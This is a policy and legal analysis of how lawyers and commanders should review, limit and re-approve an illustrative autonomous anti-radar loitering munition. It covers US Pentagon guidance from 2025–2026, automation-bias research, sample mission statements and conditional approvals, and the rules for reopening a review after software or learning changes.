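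By February 2026, the Pentagon office meant to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described another GAO study, in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition, which mostly determines the munition's error rate. Departing from the guidelines does not necessarily break the law of war, but it may leave a lawyer without evidence she expected to have.

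Written guidance has continued to improve. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* appeared in February 2025, and a guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. DOT&E also plans to use more data from contractors' tests and early operations. This could add many more trials if the contractor used the same definition of a wrong attack and kept records of the failures. DOT&E intends to overhaul its manuals, so reviewers need to check that Manual 5000.101 is still current.

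According to the August letter, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026, which leaves outsiders with less information. A military lawyer can still request the underlying results. If DOT&E has not evaluated the munition, she should ask for the raw permission records and have a statistician from outside the programme recount the trials.

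## Which limits commanders set and what they must be told

A commander with little time to decide whether to launch the munition needs to know which limits she can change and what is likely to go wrong where she plans to use it. She will not read its raw permission records, so the reviewer should check that somebody has described the likely errors in words she can use. The reviewer should also check that the weapon gives her control of the right limits.

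### Who sets what

Sari describes target selection as narrowing over several stages and never done entirely by a machine. The munition's settings can follow those stages.

| Who sets it | Settings on the munition | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Sensor thresholds, age limits for evidence, recovery rules, the library of radars it can recognize | Only after new tests and a lawyer's check |
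| Commander | Which radars from the library to attack, area, duration, number of attacks, control status | Before each mission, within the limits of the legal assessment |
| Operator | Hold, abort, and approval of a single target if the control status requires it | During the flight |

Engineers should fix the thresholds because the test results apply only to the values tested. If a commander could choose among five values for each of eight thresholds, there would be 390,625 possible versions of the weapon, and a programme of 300 trials would leave nearly all of them untested.

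Commanders will also want looser limits when a war goes badly. Bell (2025) draws this lesson from submarine warfare in *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper. Before the First World War, the rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and ensure the crew's safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned these rules in 1915 under pressure from a British blockade. The United States had supported them, but it waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War. If a commander cannot change a threshold in the field, she must at least ask someone under less pressure to change it.

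The commander sets the area, the hour and the target types because the right settings depend on that day's intelligence. These settings also have legal weight because they are the commander's main way to limit the effects of a weapon that finds its own targets. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), treats an attack as indiscriminate if nobody directs it at a specific military objective or if its effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires.

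American officials have rejected a weapon over this problem. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over a larger area or a longer flight. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, adds that a data link could have solved the problem but would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities. The invented munition's original box covers 200 square kilometres, about a quarter more than the LOCAAS search area.

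The operator has only seconds, so her commands should be few and should mostly reduce what the weapon may do. She should not need anyone's permission to stop an attack. An abort order ends attacks for the rest of the flight. A hold suspends them until she lifts it, and the munition then repeats all its checks. The designers should rename the hold button, because "weapons hold" is also a control status that still allows some attacks, and the double meaning of "ready" has already caused problems for Patriot crews.

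Some limits don't fit into one group. The five-second minimum in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would be a fixed rule that commanders could waive. The required level of certainty is harder to classify. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that a planned attack where civilians may be present demands high certainty, while troops who are about to be overrun can accept less. If he is right, engineers cannot choose one level for every mission, but they can offer two or three tested profiles, such as "strict" and "standard", for the commander to choose from without changing the numbers. The lawyer would have to review each profile, including the least strict.

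### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders already give each unit one of three weapons control statuses, which are standing orders on how certain the unit must be before it fires. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in the conservative Claremont Institute's publication The American Mind, proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. The middle column below follows that piece, and the last column applies the idea to the munition.

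| Status | Meaning for a human crew | Possible meaning for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a specific order | Attack only a truck that the operator has approved |
| Tight | Fire only at targets positively identified as hostile | Attack a truck if all eight conditions are met |
| Free | Fire at any target not positively identified as friendly | Not available |

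The proposal has several advantages. Every commander knows the terms, investigators can find out who set a status, and the status can vary with the surroundings. The article would allow "tight" or "free" against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict but require "hold" in the middle of Tehran, because it would reserve the most permissive statuses for places where telling targets from civilians is simple. The strait is normally full of merchant ships, however, so a commander would have to check that they had left.

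The main difficulty is defining "positively identified". An officer identifying a radar truck may combine its signal, a camera picture, a report that an enemy battery moved in overnight and the crew's behaviour, and may notice something odd that no checklist mentions. Recognition software uses only a match score and counts the truck as identified if the score passes a threshold. The Tornado shot down over Kuwait met the Patriot system's criteria for a hostile missile, so a "weapons tight" order would not have protected it if meeting those criteria had counted as positive identification.

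"Free" is worse for a weapon that attacks ground targets. Read literally, it could allow the munition to attack a grain lorry, because the lorry has not been positively identified as friendly. A human crew would still have to obey the law of war and would normally recognize the lorry as civilian, but the software would apply only the rule its programmers had written. The self-defence exception under "hold" should also be removed, because it exists to protect a crew and the munition has none. If programmers copied the exception into the software, a radar that only tracked the munition might count as an attacker.

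The familiar words are therefore safe to use only if the developer defines what evidence each status requires for that weapon. The lawyer should review those definitions. A commander could then set "hold" for flight paths near the town and "tight" over the western farmland.

### Presets on warships

Some naval air defence systems give crews more options than three statuses. Phalanx has a simple switch to automatic, but the larger Aegis system has several modes. According to Deveraux, the Aegis crew sets parameters and conditions that determine how much authority the machine has.

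Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the presets that Aegis crews call doctrine statements. Each one links a type of threat, defined by features such as speed and altitude, to a level of automation. A crew could let the ship fire by itself at a fast missile just above the waves but require a sailor's order for anything that might be an aircraft. Officers can write and test these combinations before the ship reaches dangerous waters, then activate the ones that suit the situation.

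For the munition, the useful part of this practice is preparing whole combinations in advance. A commander under pressure can choose "western farmland, morning, strict" more reliably than she can enter six numbers. But a preset can also contain a mistake, as the Vincennes's standing guidance on aircraft from Iran did.

A warship's crew can also watch the ship's own radar picture and switch the system back to human control, which the munition's operator may not be able to do. Work considers the ability to switch back quickly especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Once the munition loses its link, nobody can change its preset, so the commander has to choose one that will still be acceptable if the link never returns.

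### Where the human judgment happens

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but barely specifies what a commander must do to supply it. CNAS's annotated text shows that the directive covers the use of autonomous weapons as well as their development. But Breaking Defense (2026) published an opinion piece complaining that the directive offers no doctrine for putting human involvement into practice. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short directive.

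Robert Work proposed seven principles for using autonomous weapons, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They require anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon to have enough information about its performance, the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians. Once that person has deliberately decided to carry out a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the attack without further supervision. Work gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Approving each strike individually would take 40 operators.

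This argument is good for the last few seconds of an attack but, as with the ship's gun, much weaker for a munition that searches for an hour. Work's own account of LOCAAS supports the distinction, since the length of the search was one of the Pentagon's concerns.

Deveraux also puts the important human decisions before launch. A human is always "in the loop", he argues, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He would base policy on four pillars:

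- Certification: the services train and certify the people who plan for and operate these weapons.
- Authority: policy states which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controls less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: staffs work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, time without human contact and target types for each phase of the operation.
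- Accountability: units investigate unintended attacks and report them, perhaps to a database like the one for aviation accidents.

The checklist is more useful to a reviewer than the claim that a human is always in the loop, which is equally true of a careless launch. A lawyer can see whether a staff completed the checklist and what they answered. The staff would also face some hard choices in completing it. Deveraux suggests that policy might rule out attacks on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones, but he lists air-defence systems among the targets that are easy to distinguish. The munition's targets are air-defence radars on wheeled trucks, which could fit either description. A staff would have to decide which one fits each model, and might exclude those that resemble ordinary lorries.

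His example of a supply route shows how a plausible restriction can fail. He suggests that loitering munitions there might attack only groups of three or more vehicles. This would spare a single farmer, but not three families fleeing together or a convoy of food aid.

In another of his scenarios, an operator supervises a swarm of small drones that protects a unit from enemy drones. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can let the swarm act alone so that the operator can join the fight. This loosens supervision when people are least able to think about the consequences. The risk may be tolerable because the swarm attacks other drones, but planners should define beforehand when the swarm may act alone, and a lawyer should review its unsupervised mode.

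Bell asks for more human control after launch than Work does. He defines meaningful human control as requiring situational awareness, a system whose actions people can interpret, the ability to intervene and clear accountability. His controls become stricter as the weapon becomes more autonomous. If communications fail, he would allow only limited responses, under strict conditions that people had programmed in advance. Bell's approach suits the munition better than Work's principles do, although it means giving up some attacks under jamming.

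In his August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli summarizes a recent essay in Military Review, the US Army's professional journal. By his account, the essay recommends that commanders encode target-selection standards and attack guidance into the engagement logic. They should then supervise the weapon continuously and withdraw its delegated authority if it becomes less reliable or conditions change. Except under the recovery rule that Oktenli would add, commanders can withdraw authority only over a working link. The authority a commander delegates to the munition should therefore expire automatically if the link stays down.

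All these proposals need someone to be responsible for doctrine and training. Deveraux suggests that the Army's centres for artillery or aviation could do it. A planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October 2026, might eventually take over. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo has since set deadlines for working out the details. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, has published draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

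### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt suggests that a commander could sign an advance control directive for a period when nobody can intervene in what a weapon does. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive that says which treatments she would accept if she became unable to decide. The commander's directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the records it must keep and the commander's tolerance for risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's.

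Before signing, the commander would practice using the weapon in a simulation that runs at a speed people can follow. An instructor could compress the munition's hour of flight into ten minutes, then slow down the fraction of a second in which it regains permission to attack. Practicing this way seems a better way to learn how the weapon behaves than reading a specification.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Medical directives often fail to produce the outcomes patients wanted because illness develops in ways nobody discussed, and war is at least as unpredictable. She replies that people can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. But the munition can still apply the agreed rules to a situation the commander never imagined, so it remains important to keep its flight short and its area of operation small.

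Most usefully, Devitt argues that a commander who was given only some of the relevant information cannot be morally responsible for the result, much as a patient's signature means little if the doctor withheld important facts. She would require the commander who signs to know the weapon intimately, but senior leaders would need only a summary of its main decision points and limits.

### Does a commander need to know the thresholds?

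This seems to conflict with Oktenli's claim that commanders need not control each sensor threshold. The objection is that a commander who does not know the confidence threshold at which the weapon will attack cannot judge whether she has taken every feasible precaution. She also cannot honestly answer for the result, because someone else decided how much doubt to accept.

But the threshold itself would tell her very little. Suppose engineers raise the required match score from 0.90 to 0.97. Even an expert could not say from those numbers how many farm vehicles the munition would hit. Now suppose that testers report the consequences for 100 flights over similar farmland:

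| Profile | Radars destroyed | Wrong vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.90) | 70 | 2 |
| Strict (0.97) | 50 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, the strict profile leaves 20 more radars intact and avoids 1.5 wrong attacks, so about 13 more radars survive for each wrong attack avoided. The commander can decide whether to accept that tradeoff. She can ask whether another weapon could destroy those 13 with less risk to civilians. She can also choose the strict profile in harvest season, when the fields are full of vehicles.

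The testers should give the commander a range as well as an average. Devitt cites research that found a range helps people judge how strong the evidence is, though they also need to know how the results are distributed within it. It also found that uncertainty can delay decisions and that training beforehand helps people decide faster. If the tests included too few flights to tell the two profiles apart, the testers should tell the commander that too.

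So Oktenli is right about match scores, but not about every threshold, because some have a plain meaning on the ground. If the munition checks for people within 50 metres of a truck, a commander who knows of a farmhouse 60 metres from the road needs to know the 50-metre limit. She also needs to know how many seconds after a lost link the munition stops attacking. Her lawyer should have access to the full list of thresholds in case either of them has a question the summary does not answer.

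A signed summary can also be misused to shift blame onto the commander. Devitt refers to the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. If a developer conceals a known fault, the commander's signature should not make her responsible for it. The developer and the testers should sign for their own figures.

### Trusting the weapon too much or too little

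Even a well-informed commander relies on operators, and people tend to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than procedures assume. This tendency is called automation bias, and the Patriot crews' trust in their system was one example.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

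People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. In one experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts, including some mistakes. The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans'. An operator who has seen the munition mistake one lorry for a radar might likewise go on to reject good targets.

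Experience with AI affects whether people trust its advice too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore make operators worse at supervising the munition than no course would.

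None of these experiments tested trained soldiers with a real weapon, so the percentages do not apply directly to such soldiers. The experiments also do not show that people would do better alone. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to mistaken identification, mostly by human operators.

Testers can measure the problem for the munition itself by mixing 50 wrong targets into a long series of realistic ones and counting how many the operators approve. If the operators approve 20 of the 50, and 1 per cent of the targets the munition proposes on a real mission are wrong, about 0.4 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong. This assumes that the operators approve all the good targets and that the mistakes in the test resemble those on a real mission. Each operator in the test should supervise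 as many munitions as they will in the field.

### A one-page statement

Before each mission, the commander should receive a page like the following. All its figures are illustrative.

| Heading | What the commander reads |
|---|---|
| Mission | One munition, 06:00 to 07:00, over farmland 17 by 10 kilometres. Planners have moved the eastern edge 3 kilometres away from the town. Strict profile, weapons tight. |
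| What it will attack | One truck-mounted radar of the three models on today's list. Its receiver and camera must agree, and the camera must show nobody within 50 metres. Nobody has to approve the attack. |
| What it will never do | Begin a dive after receiving an abort order, after more than 5 seconds without contact, or too late to finish by 07:00. Change its own area or target list. |
| Expected errors in clear weather | No wrong attacks in 300 independent trials, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 100. It misses about 1 radar in 10. |
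| Expected errors in smoke | No wrong attacks, but only 10 trials. As many as 1 attack in 4 could be wrong. Do not launch if there is smoke over the area. |
| Known weaknesses | Civilian weather radars on army-style trucks deceive both sensors. The camera cannot see people inside a truck or under trees. False satellite signals could lead the munition to attack outside the area. |
| What makes it stop | An order from the operator, a person near the truck, 2 seconds without a clear view, 5 seconds without contact, or an uncertain position. It cannot turn away in the last 2 seconds of a dive. |
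| What lets it resume | After a brief loss of contact or position, it may resume by itself twice, once the fault has clearly ended and it has repeated its checks. After smoke, the operator must confirm a clear view using another drone. After an abort order, nothing. |
| When to call it off | People start to flee through the area, a civilian weather radar arrives, or headquarters cancels the air raid that this attack supports. |
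| Who is responsible | The developer signs for the rules, the testers for the error figures, the lawyer for the legal limits and the commander for the decision to launch. |

The row of things the munition will never do leaves out "attack outside the area" because false satellite signals can give the munition a wrong position, and then even a proved rule fails. A commander who reads "never" will reasonably stop worrying about that danger. The row should list only rules that do not depend on the munition perceiving the world correctly. Other failures belong under errors or weaknesses.

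The statement should apply only to the software version the testers used and to the conditions it describes. If the weather changes before launch, the staff have to replace the figures or postpone the flight.

The lawyer can test the page on a commander who has not seen the weapon before. For example, the lawyer might ask what the munition will do if smoke covers the truck halfway through a dive, or if the operator sends an abort order one second before impact. If the commander answers wrongly, the staff should rewrite the page before anyone signs it.

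## Writing the legal opinion and reviewing later changes

The legal limits on the commander's page come from the reviewer's written opinion. The reviewer can approve the munition, approve it with conditions, send it back to the developer or refuse it.

Few weapons that find their own targets are lawful almost everywhere they might be used, so unconditional approval rarely suits them. For this munition, it would cover flights over the town. The reviewer should send the munition back if the developer can still fix the problem, such as software that restores permission after one good image or a lack of testing in smoke. The reviewer should refuse it if no available redesign or workable condition would make its expected use lawful. Suppose the army wanted it to attack ordinary lorries that soldiers had borrowed. The camera cannot tell these from lorries full of fleeing families, and keeping the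 munition away from all civilian traffic would leave almost nowhere to use it.

In an article for weapon developers, the British barristers' firm Pump Court Chambers expects that reviews of AI-enabled weapons will increasingly set conditions for lawful use. This is sensible, but it also lets a reviewer approve a poor weapon by describing circumstances in which it would be a good one. A commander cannot be sure of meeting the condition "Use only where no civilians are present", because nobody can know who will enter the area in the next hour. "Use in accordance with the law of war" adds nothing. Before writing a condition, the reviewer should ask who will carry it out and how anyone would notice if they didn't.

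### What a conditional approval contains

A conditional approval needs to state the exact software version, the approved uses, the conditions of use, the supporting evidence and the events that end the approval. A version number alone doesn't reliably identify the software, because a programmer can change a file and forget to update the number. The developer should also supply a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files. Changing a single character in the files produces a different code, so the crew can check before launch that they have the reviewed version.

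The evidence belongs in the opinion because the next reviewer has to know which facts it depended on, including the gaps. For the munition, the main terms might read as follows, with all figures illustrative:

1. This approval covers recognition software 7.1 and blocking program 4.2 with the strict profile, as identified by the fingerprints in the annex. The software must not learn during flight.
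2. Forces may use the munition against the three listed models of truck-mounted radar, over open farmland at least 3 kilometres from any town, for up to 60 minutes and one attack per flight.
3. They may not launch it into smoke. It may attack only while in contact with an operator, who may supervise no more than four munitions.
4. It may regain permission to attack by itself twice per flight, after a brief loss of contact or position. After smoke, an operator must confirm a clear view from another drone. Nothing restores permission after an abort order.
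5. The approval relies on the proofs of the attack rules and on 300 independent trials in clear weather without a wrong attack. Only 10 trials took place in smoke.
6. The approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if the law or the planned use changes or anyone changes the software beyond the limits in the annex. A wrong attack suspends it until a lawyer has reviewed the cause.

Commanders may object to the last sentence because one accident could ground every munition in the middle of a battle. As a fallback, the reviewer could offer to keep the munition in use under "hold", with an operator approving each target, until the investigation ends.

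### Which changes reopen the review

American rules differ on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, two Army officers writing for the Lieber Institute, cite a Defense Department directive that requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. The Army's own rule is narrower, invalidating the original legal opinion if a modification substantially changes a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

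The UN wording also covers changes with a material impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets.

The Army's test works well for hardware, but software changes are harder to classify. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), the law professor Michael Meier describes Ukrainian soldiers who fit anti-tank weapons and cluster munitions to small drones. Adding a cluster munition to a camera drone clearly changes the drone's effects.

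| Change to the munition | Army test: substantially different use or effects? | UN test: material impact on targeting? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New map of the same area | No | Usually not | Check automatically that the town and the no-strike list are still there |
| Position-error limit raised from 20 to 30 metres | Probably not | Arguably | A lawyer looks again at the conditions on area and protected sites |
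| Recognizer retrained on new pictures | Unclear, because the targets are the same but the errors may differ | Yes, if its errors change noticeably | Test again and show a lawyer the results |
| Rocket launchers added as targets | Yes | Yes | Review the new target type in full |
| Permission returns after three clear checks instead of ten | Probably not | Arguably | Review the recovery rule again, with new smoke tests |

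The last row is the most worrying. In the earlier smoke example with independent errors, cutting the requirement from ten checks to three raises the chance of wrongly regaining permission within 3 seconds from about 2 in a billion to about 2.5 per cent. Yet an engineer could truthfully say that the munition still attacks the same radars with the same warhead. A lawyer could argue that "anticipated effects" include additional wrong attacks, but she shouldn't have to win that argument every time someone shortens a delay. The UN wording is better here, although people can still disagree about what is material.

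A more practical question for the developer is whether the new version could attack in any situation where the reviewed version would have held fire. A model checker can answer this for the fixed rules by comparing the two versions in every state. For the recognizer, testers can only replay recordings and look for new mistakes.

This question also reveals changes that sound safer than they are. An engineer might report raising the score required to identify a person as a "stricter threshold," but the change makes the munition less cautious because it will overlook more people. The same description would be accurate for a radar, where raising the required score makes the munition more cautious.

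The developer should compare each update with the version the lawyer reviewed, not with the previous release. Suppose an update reopens the review only if it adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the rate of wrong attacks. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, ten updates could raise the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent without reopening the review.

Comparing software will not reveal a change in how people use it. As Pump Court Chambers points out, using the same system in a different environment can raise the legal questions again. An army that moved the munition from farmland to a port would need a new review even if the software fingerprints matched.

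### Changes made at the front

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors no longer recognize the tanks. Engineers could retrain the software, sometimes within hours. But if the change needs a new legal review, the Army sends it to one national security law office working for the Judge Advocate General. They call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation in battle.

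The retraining may create a new error even though tanks were already approved targets. Farmers use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over heaps of animal feed, and software that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might attack one of these heaps, perhaps with a farmer beside it. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define when retraining a reviewed system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

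One proposal is for lawyers in individual units to write preliminary reviews. Higher authorities would still give final approval but would delegate more during combat operations. Headquarters could also review a basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. A board in the central office could put urgent cases first, using AI to help sort them.

Meier would likewise move reviews to lawyers nearer the front, with central reviewers helping to keep the results consistent. A July 2025 order encouraged the American military to buy small drones quickly, and one of his concerns is that moving these purchasing decisions to lower levels could put weapons on the battlefield without any review. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers off-the-shelf and rapid-fielding purchases, so a brigade that buys drones this way still needs a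 legal review.

Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that cutting paperwork will not be enough, because testing a machine-learning system can take longer than producing its next version. They also think a review comes too late if it starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy, because any fault it finds must then be corrected in every version already built on the faulty one.

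One proposal would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies in the United States and other NATO countries, so that review runs alongside development. The companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and the advisers would add no new layer of oversight. This could work very well for faults like the munition's missing recovery rule, which a lawyer might notice long before the weapon was built. But a company with something to hide can choose not to ask for advice. An adviser who has spent a year improving a design may also be reluctant to reject it, so a different lawyer should sign the opinion.

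### Clearing an urgent update

More lawyers at lower levels would help most with new uses and new warheads, which a unit's lawyer can see for herself. She would have much more trouble assessing a retrained recognizer, because its errors appear only in test results and the engineers may be thousands of miles away. Two brigades could also reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

The extra lawyers may not be available. The Department of War's memo *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* ordered a review of how the department, which Congress still calls the Department of Defense, allocates legal staff and duties. According to Defense One (2026), the memo suggested giving acquisition to civilian lawyers and leaving operational law to uniformed ones. A weapons review involves both, so if the services adopt that split, they will need to decide who reviews a weapon that soldiers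 modify in the field.

Pre-approved ranges would suit settings that are simple numbers. The lawyer might allow engineers to set the age limit for images anywhere between 1 and 2 seconds, provided that testers had tried both ends. But as with a commander's choice of thresholds, each extra setting multiplies the versions to test, and the weapon could still behave badly somewhere between the tested values. A test programme could probably support no more than two or three adjustable settings.

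Automated checks with human sign-off look more promising for retraining. Suppose a computer replays recordings of 20,000 vehicles and other objects overnight and finds 15 civilian objects that the new recognizer mistakes for targets but the old one did not. A tester and a lawyer can look at the 15 pictures in the morning. If nine show heaps under tyres, they have found the fault before it harms the farmer. The check can find only mistakes that the recordings reveal, and a reviewer may give the fortieth update in a month no more thought than an operator gives the fortieth target.

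None of this replaces the trials that the old version passed, and nobody can fly 300 new trials in an afternoon. The army could still use the updated version the same day if an operator had to approve every target. Investigators could later check what those targets really were. The operator's approvals shouldn't count as this check, because operators tend to trust the machine. If 300 independent target nominations in a row turned out to be correct, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong in those conditions, and the lawyer could consider allowing attacks without individual approval.

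### Weapons that keep learning

People make all the changes above, but a weapon could also change its own behaviour by continuing to learn after fielding. Many lawyers who write about such weapons favour repeated reviews in the field.

Under Article 36, a state should discover legal problems before it uses a weapon. But if a drone learns a new way of choosing targets on Monday and a lawyer doesn't examine the change until Friday, the drone may have spent four days attacking in a way that nobody had reviewed.

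Repeated reviews can still satisfy the article if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. They are therefore lawful only within limits that depend on the legal risk of what the weapon can learn. For example, a reusable version of the munition might learn to save fuel while circling. Little that it learned about fuel would endanger civilians, so a yearly review might be enough. If it learned where radars are usually hidden, it might begin to spend more time near villages, and the reviewer would want an earlier review. If it could learn what a radar looks like, a few misleading examples might lead it to target grain lorries. A reviewer could probably not foresee all such changes even a day ahead, so repeated review would not make that design acceptable without firm limits on what it could learn.

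Some learning only improves how a weapon pursues an approved goal. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle needs no new review if the risk to civilians stays the same. But it does need one if it learns to fire when vehicles slow down between houses, because it hits more often then. Although its goal would be the same, it would be firing closer to civilians than the original reviewer expected.

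Forty drones that learn from different experiences may become forty slightly different weapons, and a lawyer may not be able to reach them during a battle. Reviews should probably be scheduled by number of flights rather than by date, since a busy drone can learn more in a week than an idle one learns in a year. Software could report when a drone's behaviour has changed, but a person would still have to decide whether the change mattered.

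The draft approval avoids these problems by forbidding the munition to learn in flight. The ban loses very little, because the munition flies for only an hour. The developer can use its recordings to train a new version and submit it for review like any other update.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

The Pentagon issued several measures in late 2026 to get drones and software into use faster. One of them, Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September, directly changes legal review, though only for counter-drone weapons. It requires officials to treat delays in approving these weapons as operational risks, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026).

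According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lawyers should generally finish the required legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the services must share completed reviews. Officials should grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memorandum does not authorize anyone to break the law, so the legal standard stays the same.

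Ten days may be plenty for a jammer that another service has already reviewed, but it would be very little for a gun with new engagement logic. Some supervised defensive guns are also exempt from the senior officials' review, so those ten days might be the only time anyone outside the programme examines the rules of attack. The lawyer's best protection is to specify in advance that the phrase "necessary information" includes the conditions table, the proofs and the permission records. She can then reasonably argue that the ten days do not start until she has them.

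Sharing reviews will save work, but a service that relies on another's flawed opinion will repeat the flaw. Even a sound opinion may not apply to another service's weapon, because two guns of the same model may run different software. The order also tells the services not to repeat a *safety* review unless a material change creates a new risk. Developers may be tempted to apply that rule to legal reviews, even though a change that leaves a weapon safe for its crew can make it more dangerous to civilians.

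A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser. The new version drops a sentence that had a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a review before fielding. According to a footnote, the correction removes references to that deputy, so the ten-day norm presumably still stands. Officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports no matching label for the risk of approving a bad weapon, so a lawyer who needs three weeks for a review may feel pressure to finish sooner.

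New Pentagon rules on AI-assisted software may help legal reviewers. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Under the instruction, a human must review and approve any change that AI makes to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and a lawyer could use these records to trace what changed between two releases. But the human who approves a change can be an engineer, and Harper mentions no law-of-war review. The lawyer for the munition should therefore have the developer classify the blocking program and the recovery rules as safety-critical, and should ask to see each change to them.

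The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not changed legal review so far. Vincent reports that its planners want an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intended to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about powers to buy weapons. If Congress does not act, the planners expect the defence secretary to delegate the powers he already has. Each service's senior military lawyer arranges the reviews of that service's weapons. If the command bought its own weapons, it would need a lawyer to arrange their reviews, and should preferably name that lawyer before the first purchase.

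The June presidential memorandum may matter longer than any of these. According to Small Wars Journal, it orders an update of Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. A legal opinion should therefore identify the version of the directive its author used, and whoever renews the opinion after 12 months should check what has changed.

### Who can see or contest an opinion

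Article 36 gives outsiders no right to read an opinion or challenge it. Governments are more willing to describe their review procedures than to release the opinions. The U.S. Department of Defense answered questions about its process from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Australia and Israel have explained theirs at the UN talks. No government appears to publish regular figures on its opinions, let alone the texts, so outsiders cannot work out how often, if ever, reviewers refuse a weapon.

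Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who read the draft approval above would know to make smoke. But a government could publish how many weapons its lawyers approved, restricted, sent back and refused each year without revealing any thresholds.

Members of Congress receive reports on approvals and waivers under Directive 3000.09, but these cover the senior officials' decisions, not the lawyers' reasoning. Courts may become involved after an attack. Pump Court Chambers observes that courts in several countries have been willing to question companies and their managers about what they supplied and what they knew. Such a case would come too late for the people already harmed, and the court might never examine the legal opinion.

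Under the counter-drone order, people in the Pentagon who request a weapon notify the defence secretary's office if an official has not acted within 30 days. A tester who believes that a lawyer wrongly approved a weapon needs a similar way to complain. One solution would be to give a second, security-cleared lawyer from outside the programme access to the opinion and its evidence, and the power to suspend the approval.
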